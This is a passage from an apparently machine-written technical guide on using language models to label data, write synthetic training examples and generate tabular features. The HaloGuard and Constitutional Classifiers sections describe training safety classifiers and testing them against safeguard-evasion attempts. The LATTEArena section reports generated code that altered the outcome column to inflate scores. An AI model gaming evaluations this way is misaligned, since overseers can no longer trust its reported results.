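DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, caught more harmful prompts than its teacher but raised about twice as many false alarms, so it isn't clearly better. The time for the Qwen student was measured on a compressed version, whose macro-F1 on standard prompts was only 0.467.

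Every model in the table missed roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts. All of them also had an F1 of only around 0.20 on the harmful advice category in the full benchmark. da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition, which overlaps with both harmless advice and instructions for crimes, but they have not yet tested a narrower one. If they are right, rewriting the policy would help more than using a larger model.

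### How the word "you" creates a false trend

A labeling model can also make errors that follow a pattern, and these do more damage than their number suggests. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million comments from news sites, which crowd workers had already rated. A comment counts as toxic if at least half its raters called it toxic. The study asked language models the same question and looked at the comments that the raters had judged non-toxic:

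| Labeler | Flagged, no "you" | Flagged, four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| One human rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |

The count includes related words such as "your". Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but it did not label the sentence toxic when "they" replaced "you".

People use "you" more when they reply to each other. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku therefore flags more harmless comments deeper in a thread. Toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points per level of depth according to the raters' labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. A researcher who relied on Haiku would conclude, contrary to the raters' labels, that online discussions get nastier as they go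 on.

Yue and Vance tested the cause by editing the comments. Replacing "you" with "they" throughout a 5% sample removed 67% of the false rise for Haiku and 73% for Sonnet. Replacing "they" with "you" in harmless replies raised Haiku's flag rate from 9.8% to 14.6%.

The evidence suggests that the models are not detecting hostility that the raters missed. Among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting, Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8.3% with no second-person words to 42.9% with four or more. Raters who could see the comment being answered found no rise with depth either.

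Three changes to Haiku's prompt each made the false rise larger: telling it that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, showing it the comment being answered, and giving it eight labeled examples. The examples did improve its agreement with the raters.

All seven language models in the study over-flagged comments containing "you", but the effect on the trend varied. When each model flagged as many comments as the raters did, the false rise was 0.39 points per level for Haiku, 0.49 for Sonnet, about 0.2 for four of the five open models, and indistinguishable from zero for the fifth, Google's Gemma. On Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, when asked a question suited to each forum, Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 points more often than other harmless comments, compared with 16.9 points on news comments.

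### Why good agreement doesn't rule it out

Researchers usually check a labeling model by comparing it with people on a few hundred examples and reporting Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ pools comments from every depth of a thread. In an example from Yue and Vance, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A labeler catches 80% of them, but it also flags 5% of harmless comments at the top level and one percentage point more at each level down. Its κ is 0.58, and its labels make toxicity appear to rise by 0.9 percentage points per level. A second labeler that also caught 80% of toxic comments but flagged 8% of harmless ones at every depth would make the same number of errors and have the same κ, but its labels would show no rise.

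More generally, for any trend that is a weighted sum of labels, the labeler's error is:

error = (TPR − FPR − 1) × true trend + S_FP + S_TP

TPR and FPR are the shares of toxic and harmless comments that the labeler flags. The two S terms measure how much false and correct flags vary with a comment's depth in the thread. If TPR is larger than FPR, the first term can shrink a real trend but can't create one, so a false trend has to come from the S terms. False flags that vary with depth account for 90% of Haiku's error, and κ doesn't measure this variation. A labeler with a κ of 0.9, which most researchers would consider excellent, could produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

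The textbook correction divides the measured trend by TPR − FPR. For Haiku this gives roughly 0.93 / (0.65 − 0.19) = 2.02, so the correction more than doubles the false rise.

### Placing the human labels

Yue and Vance's solution, called Threadsafe, uses the language model's scores as predictions and corrects them with human labels from carefully chosen comments:

1. A simple statistical model predicts the chance p that raters would call each comment toxic, from the language model's score, the scores of some cheap classifiers, and the comment's place in the conversation. It learns at first from a small pilot sample of human labels.
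2. Each comment gets a probability π of going to human raters. The probability is higher if the comment has a large weight w in the trend (for depth, one far from the average depth) and if its label is hard to predict.
3. Raters label the chosen comments in four waves, and the predictions improve after each wave.
4. The estimate adds up the predictions for all comments and a correction from the labeled ones:

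trend = Σ w p + Σ (labeled) w (z − p) / π

Here z is 1 if the raters call the comment toxic and 0 otherwise. Suppose a comment had p = 0.3 and a 2% chance of selection, and the raters call it toxic. The prediction was too low by 0.7. The comment represents about 50 like it, so its correction is 0.7 / 0.02 = 35 times its weight. On average, over all the samples the procedure might draw, these corrections cancel the predictions' errors exactly, so a bad language model can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it.

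To test the method, Yue and Vance simulated it on fully human-labeled datasets. Its 95% intervals contained the true trend about 95% of the time, and with 1,000 to 8,000 labels they were typically three-quarters as wide as those of a method that used the same predictions but sampled comments uniformly. For the depth trend, the margin of error was 1.34 points with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels are therefore typically enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but even 8,000 are too few to tell whether toxicity falls slightly or stays flat.

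The study covers only English, and its only commercial models are the Claude models. Its standard is the majority vote of crowd workers who mostly saw each comment on its own.

The marketplace would face the same question if it used a language model to find out whether messages between buyers and sellers turn abusive as conversations get longer. The bias may not appear there, since Haiku did not over-flag "you" in a set of chatbot dialogues, where most turns address the other party. To check, the team could have people pick out 300 harmless messages from early in conversations and 300 from late in them, then compare how often the model flags each group. If the flag rates were around 10%, a difference of more than about 5 points would be hard to explain by chance.

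## Synthetic training examples for small classifiers

A labeling model needs real text to work on, and a marketplace that has just banned something may have very little of it. A large model can then write the examples as well as the labels. Probability notation shows what this changes. If x is a listing and y its label, a training set samples from:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

When a large model labels real listings, the text comes from P(x), the mix of things people actually post, so only the labels can be wrong. If the model also writes the listings, their mix can differ from the real one, which adds a second source of error. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) therefore concludes that labeling is better in theory if a team has a large pool of unlabeled text.

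A large pool may still not help much if the category is rare. Suppose 50 of every million listings offer counterfeit watches, so a catalog of 100 million contains about 5,000. A labeling model that catches all of them but also flags 0.5% of honest listings would return about 505,000 listings, of which 99% are honest.

Privacy can also make real text unavailable. Softplan, a Brazilian software company, is developing a classifier that routes court communications within public legal offices, where labeled examples are scarce and partly protected. Some categories have no examples yet. If the marketplace starts selling concert tickets next month, it will at first have no fake ticket listings to train on.

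### Text first or facts first

Suppose the marketplace wants 10,000 listings for counterfeit handbags and 10,000 for genuine ones. In text-first generation, the team asks a large model for "a listing for a counterfeit handbag" and stores the result under that label. The text may not fit the label. The model might write "Leather tote, barely used, receipt included", which no reader could tell from a listing for a genuine handbag. It might also refuse, and the refusal would then be stored as a counterfeit listing.

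Filtering can remove some bad examples. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had the large model judge each of its own examples against the task description and checked a subset by hand. The hand check matters because a model judging its own examples may repeat the misunderstanding that produced a bad one.

Specification-first generation starts with facts. A program draws them at random and applies a fixed rule to get the label. The model then writes a listing that contains those facts:

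| | Listing A | Listing B |
|---|---|---|
| Brand named | yes | yes |
| Price compared with the shop price | 40% | 40% |
| Origin that the seller reveals | another workshop made it | bought in the brand's own shop |
| Label from the rule | counterfeit | honest |

The label is correct for the imaginary bag because nobody has to infer it from the text. But the model can leave out the decisive fact. If listing A never mentions the other workshop, the classifier learns to flag a bag that looks genuine, so the team has to check that the text includes the evidence. The rule also covers only what a program can express. Code can pick a price and an origin, but it can't express sarcasm as a list of facts, and it produces only the kinds of counterfeit that the team thought of.

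### From written rules to a classifier at Anthropic

The company Anthropic used something close to text-first generation, with written rules in place of a one-line request. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe classifiers that block requests for dangerous information, such as help with chemical weapons, and answers that contain it. The training data came from six steps:

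1. People write a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted topics. Acquiring restricted chemicals is on one side, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the other.
2. A language model writes questions that cover all the topics. The team uses a model without the usual safety training, since an ordinary one would refuse.
3. The same model writes both harmful and harmless answers to each question.
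4. A prompted language model removes any refusals that slipped through.
5. The team multiplies the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, which varies the wording but keeps the meaning.
6. The team adds harmless questions and answers collected from outside contractors.

The team covers a new danger by editing the constitution and running the steps again. It did this for chemical weapons after testing an earlier prototype. Sharma and colleagues stress that the permitted topics are essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

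The chemical-weapons classifiers are fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they are small only compared with the models they protect. In automated tests, the system with classifiers refused over 95% of held-out attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 14% without them. On real traffic, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to answer by 23.7%. The increase in refusals on real traffic is the most useful evidence about the synthetic data, because those requests came from users and not from the generator.

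### Why almost half of HaloGuard's examples are harmless near misses

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, applies Anthropic's approach to two freely available classifiers with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. They sort chatbot prompts into safe and unsafe before the chatbot answers. The constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and the final dataset has 1,259,451 prompts:

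| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a harmful topic | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The large middle group is there to stop the classifier from learning a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with the real distinction. In the marketplace, the word "replica" could become one. In a simple classifier that adds up word weights (naive Bayes), the weight of a word is:

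w = ln[ P(word | banned) / P(word | allowed) ]

If "replica" appears in 90% of the counterfeit examples and 1% of the honest ones, its weight is 4.5, and the classifier will probably flag a museum shop's replica of a Roman coin. If the team adds enough honest listings like this one to raise the 1% to 60%, the weight falls to 0.4, and the classifier has to rely on the rest of the text.

Astroware builds such near misses by writing a harmless counterpart to every harmful subcategory. The counterpart has the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as legal analysis, history, journalism or detection. Chakrabarti and colleagues used a similar method in CoPE, but they kept the text the same and changed the policy instead of the writer's purpose. The ordinary harmless prompts are there to stop the classifier from flagging everyday requests far from any forbidden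 topic. Astroware gives no results for other mixes, so its report doesn't show whether 47.9% is better than, say, 30%.

The company also found that generated prompts were too tidy and usually longer than requested. It therefore gave the generator real prompts to imitate, mostly from public datasets, and asked for shorter text than it wanted. Each harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart imitate the same style, so the classifier can't use style to infer the label.

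The classifier also learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm, because an early version of the training data included translations of only the harmful prompts. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The team then translated both the harmful and the harmless examples into 46 languages. It also found a Swahili refusal among the examples labeled harmless, which the filter for refusals had missed because it looked for English phrases.

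On seven public tests, the smaller model averaged an F1 of 90.9%, against 87.0% for the best rival, which has 7 billion parameters. Its biggest leads were on ToxicChat and WildGuard. Some of the prompts that the generator imitated came from the training portions of both datasets, so some of the lead may come from familiarity with the style of those tests. The report gives the larger model's false-alarm rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

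The translations did not solve the language problem. In Astroware's multilingual test, the smaller model flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in South Asian languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.1% in English. The report attributes this to thin coverage in those languages, including a small share of harmful examples. But the share of harmful examples it reports for Chinese, Japanese and Korean was even smaller, and the model flagged 22.5% of safe prompts in those languages, so something else must explain at least part of the problem.

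### Labels from code at Softplan

Softplan's classifier decides which unit of a legal office should handle a court communication, how urgent it is, and whether a court has issued an injunction. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification-first generator of training examples for this classifier. The program samples the responsible unit, the legal matter, the deadline, any injunction and several other facts, then sets every label by fixed rules. For example, an injunction makes the urgency at least level 3, and a deadline in hours makes it level 4.

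The program builds the text from themes, templates and phrases that the team drafted with a language model's help. The team splits this material into training, validation, selection and test sets that share no items or paraphrases, so memorizing the training phrases does not help a classifier on the other sets.

The team looks for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on surface features alone, such as the text's length, its metadata or the presence of a certain phrase. It compares the result with the same classifier's result on randomly shuffled labels. If the classifier does better on the true labels, the surface features help predict the label, and the team rewrites the material. The team also plants shortcuts on purpose to check that the test can detect them.

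Some surface features are legitimate evidence for a label. If an institution isn't a party to a case, the communication probably doesn't concern it, so Antunes and colleagues allow that clue for that one label. In the marketplace, a very low price is fair evidence that a handbag is fake, but the length of the listing isn't.

The evidence for the method is still thin. After training on public and synthetic data, the classifier routed 37.6% of 165 synthetic communications to the right unit in four invented organizations it had never seen, compared with 15.2% for a keyword search. Softplan then trained it further on 32,000 real legal documents, sorted into 28 types. On 9,092 other documents, it agreed with the language model Softplan already used 91.2% of the time, compared with 90.2% for a simple word-counting classifier. The gain was larger on rare types. But Softplan did not train the same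 model on the real documents alone, so the result doesn't show what the synthetic stage added. The labels also came from a language model, not people.

### How synthetic text compares with real text

Studies of older language models generally found that real text made better training data than synthetic text. *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), a review, describes a comparison on ten tasks in which real data always gave better results. The gap was small on tasks with clear-cut answers and larger on subjective ones. Another survey, *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), reports that synthetic examples helped most when there were very few real ones.

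Newer work shows that the task still matters a great deal. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, trained the same encoder on human-written or model-written datasets of equal size and tested it on human data. The table gives the best result from any of the four generators, which had between 7 billion and 12 billion parameters:

| Task | Measure | Synthetic | Human |
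|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment on a five-point scale | accuracy | 43.0% | 58.1% |
| Emotions in a post, several allowed | overlap with the right set | 40.8% | 59.0% |
| Part of speech of each word | accuracy | 82.2% | 93.0% |
| Grammatical links between words | accuracy | 24.9% | 93.2% |

The models were worst at grammatical links, where they often wrote invalid structures. Larger generators might narrow the gaps, but more elaborate prompts did not consistently change how the encoder learned from the examples.

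Pecher and colleagues used a larger generator, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, put ten real examples in its prompt, and covered 11 languages and simpler categories. With up to about 100 training examples, a small model learned as much from synthetic text as from human-labeled text. Beyond that, it kept improving with more human-labeled examples but mostly stopped improving with more synthetic ones. With 400 examples, training on human-labeled text gave scores up to 10 percentage points higher in languages with few or moderate resources, such as Welsh and Swahili, and up to 5 points higher in English and German.

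The small models often outperformed the model that generated their training data. In low-resource languages, they scored up to 40 points higher at recognizing what a user wants from a voice assistant. In English and German, though, a fine-tuned encoder scored about 5 points lower than the generator at classifying sentiment as positive or negative. The comparison somewhat favors the small models, because the generator classified without any examples, while the synthetic data was based on ten real ones.

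*Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) found that a simple classifier trained only on synthetic text matched or beat open language models on every task except sentiment. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) compared synthetic with human-written training data for classifying software requirements. Synthetic data gave an F1 15.4 points higher on defects and 7.8 higher on security, but 9.5 lower on functional requirements. The classifier trained on human-written data had an F1 of only 37.2% on defects, so it was easy to beat.

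The results suggest that synthetic text works best when the categories differ in subject matter and there are only dozens of real examples. The marketplace could reasonably start training a fake-ticket classifier on synthetic examples. Synthetic listings would probably add little for counterfeit handbags, where the marketplace already has thousands of confirmed cases.

### Near copies

One reason synthetic data stops helping is that a model asked for 10,000 handbag listings tends to write the same few over and over. A common measure of overlap between two texts is the Jaccard similarity of their sets of words, A and B:

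J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Designer handbag, like new, comes with box" and "Designer handbag, like new, comes with dust bag" share six of nine distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity, J, is 0.67. Lago and colleagues removed near copies using an approximate version of this measure with a cutoff of 0.4. To match the size of the human dataset, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they kept. At that rate, keeping 10,000 listings would mean generating 30,000 to 250,000.

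Examples that pass the filter can still be less useful for training. When the team kept only the third of the human sentiment examples that the encoder was most confident about, accuracy was 56.5%, close to the result with all of them. The same selection from Llama's and Gemma's text gave 17.6% and 19.9%, about the same as guessing among five grades. Training on synthetic data was also unstable. A random third of the examples from Olmo, another generator, gave 17.6%, against 43.0% for its full set.

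### Live traffic has a different mix

Even good synthetic listings usually come in the wrong proportions. The marketplace's training set is half counterfeit, but suppose only one in 1,000 handbag listings on the site is. The classifier's probabilities are then far too high. If ρ is the share of counterfeits, engineers can correct the odds, p / (1 − p), as follows:

live odds = training odds × [ρ_live / (1 − ρ_live)] / [ρ_train / (1 − ρ_train)]

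A listing with a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. The correction multiplies these odds by 1/999, giving a probability of 0.9%. Antunes and colleagues make the same adjustment to the probability that none of the offered answers applies.

This works only if the real counterfeits resemble the synthetic ones and the team knows what share of live data is counterfeit. Antunes and colleagues also adjusted their classifier's confidence to fit synthetic data, then applied the adjustment to a public set of short requests with four possible answers. The average log loss rose from 0.123 to 0.232. They conclude that such adjustments don't carry over from one kind of text to another, so a team needs some real labeled examples even to set its thresholds.

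### A test from the same generator

If the generator always has counterfeiters offer "free worldwide shipping", a classifier that learns this phrase will do very well on a test set from the same generator but miss real counterfeiters who never use it. Splitting the data at random makes the test score even more misleading, because one version of a listing can end up in the training set and another in the test set.

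*HaloGuard 1.0* reduces the overlap between training and test data by keeping each prompt, its harmless counterpart and all their variations and translations on the same side of the split. Softplan's separate stocks of phrases serve a similar purpose. These precautions stop a classifier from scoring well by memorizing, but patterns common to everything the generator writes still appear in both training and test data.

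A developer's rules can also change the results of a test made by others. Astroware reviewed 1,420 cases where its classifiers disagreed with public English tests, and judged the test label wrong in 51.5% of them, based on its own constitution. Correcting those labels raised the smaller model's F1 from 90.9% to 95.3%. Some corrections look right, such as treating "Tell me a joke about men" as harmless. But the company reviewed only the disagreements, so it could not find cases where the classifier and the test were both wrong, and the corrections could only raise the score.

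The marketplace can build a better test from real listings. It could collect 300 counterfeits from brand owners' complaints and count how many the classifier catches. If it catches 80%, the margin of error is about 4.5 points. Complaints will miss fakes that also fooled the brands, however. To measure false alarms, the team could run the classifier on 20,000 random live listings and have people check only those it flags. That would be about 100 listings at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

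## Features that language models write for tabular prediction

A language model can add columns to a training set as well as rows of synthetic examples. The marketplace's listings table has a row for each listing and columns for price, category, seller rating and past clicks. Tabular prediction means using such columns to predict another, such as whether a listing will sell within a week.

Gradient-boosted trees are a standard method for this. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price is below £40, and makes one prediction for all the rows that end up together. Boosting adds up hundreds of small trees and trains each new one on the errors that remain:

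F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η · h_m(x)

Here F_{m−1} is the sum so far, h_m is the new tree, and η is a small number such as 0.1 that limits each tree's effect. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimized Feature Generation for Tabular Data via LLMs with Decision Tree Reasoning* that tree models often beat deep learning on tables, and that people commonly help the trees by adding hand-built columns, such as the product of two existing ones.

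Decision trees need features that combine columns because each split compares one column with a fixed number. To learn that buyers prefer items that are cheap for their category, the trees need a separate price threshold for each category. With 5,000 categories, that takes thousands of splits, many learned from only a few sales.

### A column from code and a column from text

A language model that receives the column names might propose the ratio of a listing's price to the median price in its category, and write one line of Python for it:

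`df["price_ratio"] = df["price"] / df["category"].map(median_price)`

The team computes the medians once from the training listings and stores them. If the grey jumper costs £27 and the median wool jumper costs £45, its ratio is 0.6. The trees can split on whether the ratio is below 0.7, and the same split works in every category. The language model runs once, and ordinary processors can then fill the column for all 100 million listings.

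Suppose the seller also wrote "small moth hole under the left arm". No column records defects, so the marketplace wants to flag listings whose seller mentions one. A keyword search for "hole" would wrongly flag "no holes or stains" and miss "has seen better days". A language model can answer the question "Does the seller mention a defect?", but it has to read every listing, including the million that sellers add or edit each day. If the team rewords the question or changes the model, it must process the whole catalog again. A frozen embedding also gives the ranker information from the text, but as hundreds of numbers that people can't interpret.

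The two columns work well together because a jumper with a ratio of 0.6 is a bargain if it has no defect but may be fairly priced if it has a moth hole.

They differ in what they can add. The formula for how much an embedding can help, I(Y; E | X), applies to any new column. Code computes its column g(X) from X, the data already in the table, so:

I(Y; g(X) | X) = 0

The price ratio makes a pattern easier for the trees to learn from a limited number of rows, but it adds no information to the table. The defect flag can add new information because it comes from text outside the table.

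When the information is already in columns, asking a model about each row is wasteful. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) make this case in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, using 4,500 profiles of company founders, 9% of whom succeeded. Answering 30 questions about every founder would take 135,000 model calls if each call answered one question. Instead, they use one call to GPT-5.2 to write 30 rules as code, such as one that checks whether a founder attended a top-50 university and has sold a company before. By their figures, this cuts model fees by over 99%. The code also gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can read and correct it.

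A rule is kept if it matches 1% to 50% of founders and those founders succeed more often than average, with a p-value below 0.05. A simple classifier then combines the rules. Its picks were right 37.5% of the time, compared with 30.0% for GPT-4o judging each founder directly. But the reported scores imply that it found about 11% of the successful founders, against about 16% for GPT-4o, so it isn't clearly better overall.

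### The CAAFE loop

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, introduced CAAFE, which writes and tests columns in a loop:

1. A person describes the table and the outcome to predict. The program adds the column names, data types, share of missing values and ten random rows.
2. The language model writes Python code for one new column and a comment on why it should help. It can also drop columns.
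3. The program runs the code. If the code crashes, the error message goes into the next prompt.
4. The program trains a classifier with and without the change, and measures accuracy and AUC on held-out rows. It does this for ten random splits of the training data.
5. If the average of the two changes is above zero, the column stays. Otherwise the program discards it.
6. The loop runs ten times.

Hollmann and colleagues tested CAAFE with GPT-4 on 14 small datasets of up to 2,000 rows. Their classifier was TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from small tables. The average AUC rose from 0.798 to 0.822, and performance improved on 11 datasets. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it improved on only six. A run took less than five minutes per dataset.

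About 77% of the average AUC gain across the 14 datasets comes from one, where the task is to tell from a tic-tac-toe board whether X has won. AUC on that dataset rose from 0.699 to 0.954. The next largest gain, 0.038, was on a dataset about whether a balance scale tips. The other 12 datasets gained about 0.003 on average, while most scores varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between random splits.

In both of the big successes, the description in the prompt includes the rule that determines the answer, which is three in a row for tic-tac-toe and weight times distance for the scale. The team had also cut these datasets to 10% and 20% of their rows, because TabPFN solved the full versions perfectly. The results show that GPT-4 can turn a written rule into a useful column when data is scarce, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for predicting which jumpers will sell.

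The comments are useful in themselves because they can make a biased feature easy for a reviewer to catch. Hollmann and colleagues made up a dataset in which the only input was a person's name and the task was to tell doctors from nurses. GPT-4 proposed a column for names ending in "a" and explained in the comment that such names are more common among women and that the professions might have a gender bias.

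### What OCTree and LLM-FE changed

CAAFE tests each proposal once and drops it if the score doesn't rise. This is a greedy search, so it can discard a column that helps only after a small correction or in combination with another column.

OCTree, a method by Nam and colleagues, repeatedly revises one new column. The language model first names a column that ought to help, then writes a rule to fill it from the existing ones. The program scores the rule, fits a small decision tree to the data with the new column, and prints the tree as if-else statements. The next prompt includes the earlier rules with their scores and trees, to show which columns and thresholds mattered. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the rule with the best validation score.

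On six datasets with described columns, XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program, had an average error of 25.9%. The average was 25.4% with CAAFE and 24.5% with OCTree, both using GPT-4o. The standard deviations were about 2 percentage points.

The names of these features can be misleading. In one of Nam and colleagues' examples, a new column for whether a patient smokes is set to yes if the patient has a fever and difficulty breathing. The column may help predict disease, but it doesn't record smoking. A proposed name can also help people decide what data to collect. When the model suggested "Age" for a table of clinical trials, the team added real ages from the US National Library of Medicine, and accuracy improved notably.

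Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy (2025), in *LLM-FE*, keep many candidate programs alive at once. They divide the programs into separate groups called islands, which all start from the same simple program and then develop independently. To write a new program, the language model receives a few successful ones from one island as examples. Within an island, programs with equal scores form a cluster, and the chance of drawing from cluster i is:

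P_i = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Here s_i is the cluster's score and τ sets how strongly the search favors the best clusters. With two clusters scoring 0.80 and 0.82, a τ of 0.02 gives the better one a 73% chance of being chosen, and a τ of 0.1 gives it 55%. A higher τ directs more of the search to weaker ideas that might lead to better ones.

### LATTEArena

The papers that introduced these methods tested them on different datasets with different models. *LATTEArena* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) broke 15 methods into their components and rebuilt them as 24 configurations with the same data, feature selection and scoring. It used 16 public datasets on which columns should matter, with 294 to about a million rows, and GPT-4o as the default model. It randomly split each dataset into training, validation and test rows six times.

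A random forest, which averages many separately trained trees, guided the search. The team then gave the new columns to AutoGluon, a program that trains and combines many kinds of model. These are the average changes in accuracy on the nine smaller classification datasets, in percentage points:

| Configuration | Validation rows | Test rows | Test rows, AutoGluon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAAFE-style | +2.04 | +0.45 | −0.34 |
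| OCTree-style | +3.20 | +0.71 | −0.54 |
| Evolutionary search with a head start | +3.23 | +0.86 | +0.12 |
| Simple prompting for compact formulas | +2.74 | +0.48 | +0.09 |
| Autofeat, no language model | +0.31 | +0.72 | +0.31 |

The table has no row for LLM-FE's own design, because it could not make progress within ten rounds without a head start. Of the 22 language-model configurations that Hao and colleagues scored, 14 made AutoGluon slightly worse on average, and none matched Autofeat, an older program that tries out mathematical formulas. In regression, where the task is to predict a number, Autofeat didn't help even on the validation rows, and the language models' gains with AutoGluon there were tiny at best.

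The drop from the first column to the second comes from overfitting to the validation rows. The search tests many features on the same rows and keeps those that score best, some of which do so by luck. The smallest dataset has only about 59 validation rows, so two extra correct predictions look like a gain of 3.4 points. On two of the large datasets, the validation and test gains were nearly equal, but AutoGluon still gained little or nothing.

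Methods that repeatedly refine a column using past scores, as OCTree does, used roughly ten times as many tokens as simple prompting. When Hao and colleagues let simple prompting use as many tokens as the best of these methods, simple prompting achieved higher validation gains. All the language-model methods were faster than Autofeat, and most took about a tenth of its time.

Python code failed more often than the other output formats. The language models referred to columns that didn't exist, and some of their code altered the outcome column, which raises the score without improving any prediction. An automated loop therefore needs to block generated code from accessing the outcome column.

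### Getting the tools to run

Schäfer, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?*, examined 53 methods, most of which don't use language models. Only 27 had public code. Their summary table lists 11 that they could install and run, though the text says 16. They could not get CAAFE to work, though they rated its code well structured. None of the 27 let the user limit both running time and memory, which matters for a job that might try thousands of columns on 100 million rows.

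They also warn that some tools use the test rows, without their labels, while building columns. The marketplace could make this mistake by computing its category medians from all listings, including next week's. Test results would then look better than live performance, because next week's prices aren't available when the ranker runs.

A marketplace that gets several tools running may still struggle to tell which is best. *SymbolLM-FE* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods that generate columns, and their average scores ranged from 79.36 to 80.02. Cheng and colleagues' own method scored highest, while CAAFE scored 79.94, Autofeat 79.75, LLM-FE 79.59 and OCTree 79.52. The scores span only 0.66 points, whereas results in the CAAFE and OCTree experiments often varied by one to four points between random splits. Running every method on the same splits makes small differences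 easier to detect, but a ranking this close could easily change with another set of datasets.

### Has the model seen the table before?

Most tests use public datasets, and many notebooks online explain which columns work on them. A language model could repeat what those notebooks say and appear to reason about the data. It could not do this for the marketplace's private table, because its training data would contain nothing about that table.

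Hollmann and colleagues included four datasets released after GPT-4's training data ended. Adding the columns GPT-4 wrote raised AUC on all four, though only by 0.0003 to 0.0102, so GPT-4's memory of the datasets can't explain every gain. They also hid the dataset descriptions and column names from GPT-4, and the average AUC fell from 0.822 to 0.800, almost the same as the 0.798 without new columns. This shows that GPT-4 relied on what the columns mean, but it doesn't rule out memory, since GPT-4 would also need the names to recognize a dataset.

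Nam and colleagues have stronger evidence that the gains don't depend on the model recognizing the datasets. They replaced the column names in 19 datasets with labels such as "x1" and rescaled the values, which makes recognition very unlikely. OCTree still cut XGBoost's average error from 16.5% to 15.7% and helped on 16 of the 19. But without names, the model couldn't use knowledge of the subject either. It was searching for features and learning from their scores, which Autofeat can do with fewer tokens, though perhaps not in less time.

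LATTEArena uses public datasets with their descriptions intact, so GPT-4o may have remembered some of them from training. If that helped, the true gains are even smaller than those in the table.

### Simple formulas

Han, Park and Lee (2025) report in *Tabular Feature Discovery With Reasoning Type Exploration* that language models overuse basic operations and often repeat themselves. Their method prompts for six kinds of reasoning, such as looking for a cause or an analogy, and favors the kinds that have produced good columns. On 59 datasets, it improved XGBoost by a median of 0.85%, compared with 0.23% for CAAFE and 0.00% for OCTree. Its mean improvement was 5.42%, so a few datasets gained far more than the rest.

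Cheng and colleagues find formulas with symbolic regression, which searches for equations that fit the data, and then have a language model turn them into columns that make sense to people. To save time, they order the columns by how strongly each is related to the outcome and try only sets of columns that are next to each other in that order. With 20 columns, this leaves 66 sets instead of more than a million. The method needed four calls to the language model, compared with 50 for OCTree.

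Simple columns have the advantage of being easy to check. The price ratio, for example, is a single division. But simple formulas are also the most likely to be ones that an engineer has already written or a strong model has already learned.

### Less to gain from a good table

Since a column that code computes from existing columns adds no information, its benefit should shrink as the model that uses it gets better at finding patterns. LATTEArena includes an extreme example, a dataset of a million poker hands where the task is to name the hand from its five cards and no single card is very predictive. Generated code raised the random forest's accuracy from 73.9% by as much as 26 points. AutoGluon gained at most 0.2 points from any configuration, presumably because it could already work out the hands from the cards.

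These studies start from public tables, whereas a production ranker may already use features that engineers have added over years. A marketplace's engineers, for example, would probably have thought of comparing prices within a category. The studies don't test such systems, so their reported gains are probably larger than a mature system would get. Generated feature code makes more sense for a new product with a few thousand rows and no engineer available to write features.

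The defect flag is more likely to help because it draws on text that the table lacks. It would still add little if the ranker already used an embedding that captured defects. Before paying to process the whole catalog, the marketplace could fill the column for a million past listings, train the current ranker with and without it, and compare the two versions on listings from a later month.

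## Replacing the encoder when everything downstream depends on it

If the marketplace switches to a better language model to fill its defect column, it can keep the old answers for a while, because a "yes" from either model means roughly the same thing. It can't mix embeddings from an old and a new encoder, because their vectors can't be meaningfully compared, even if both encoders are good.

### How a search for a pullover returns a teapot

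Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the new encoder arranges everything exactly as the old one did, but turned by 90 degrees:

| | Old encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Grey jumper | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Teapot | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Query "pullover" | (0.98, 0.20) | (−0.20, 0.98) |

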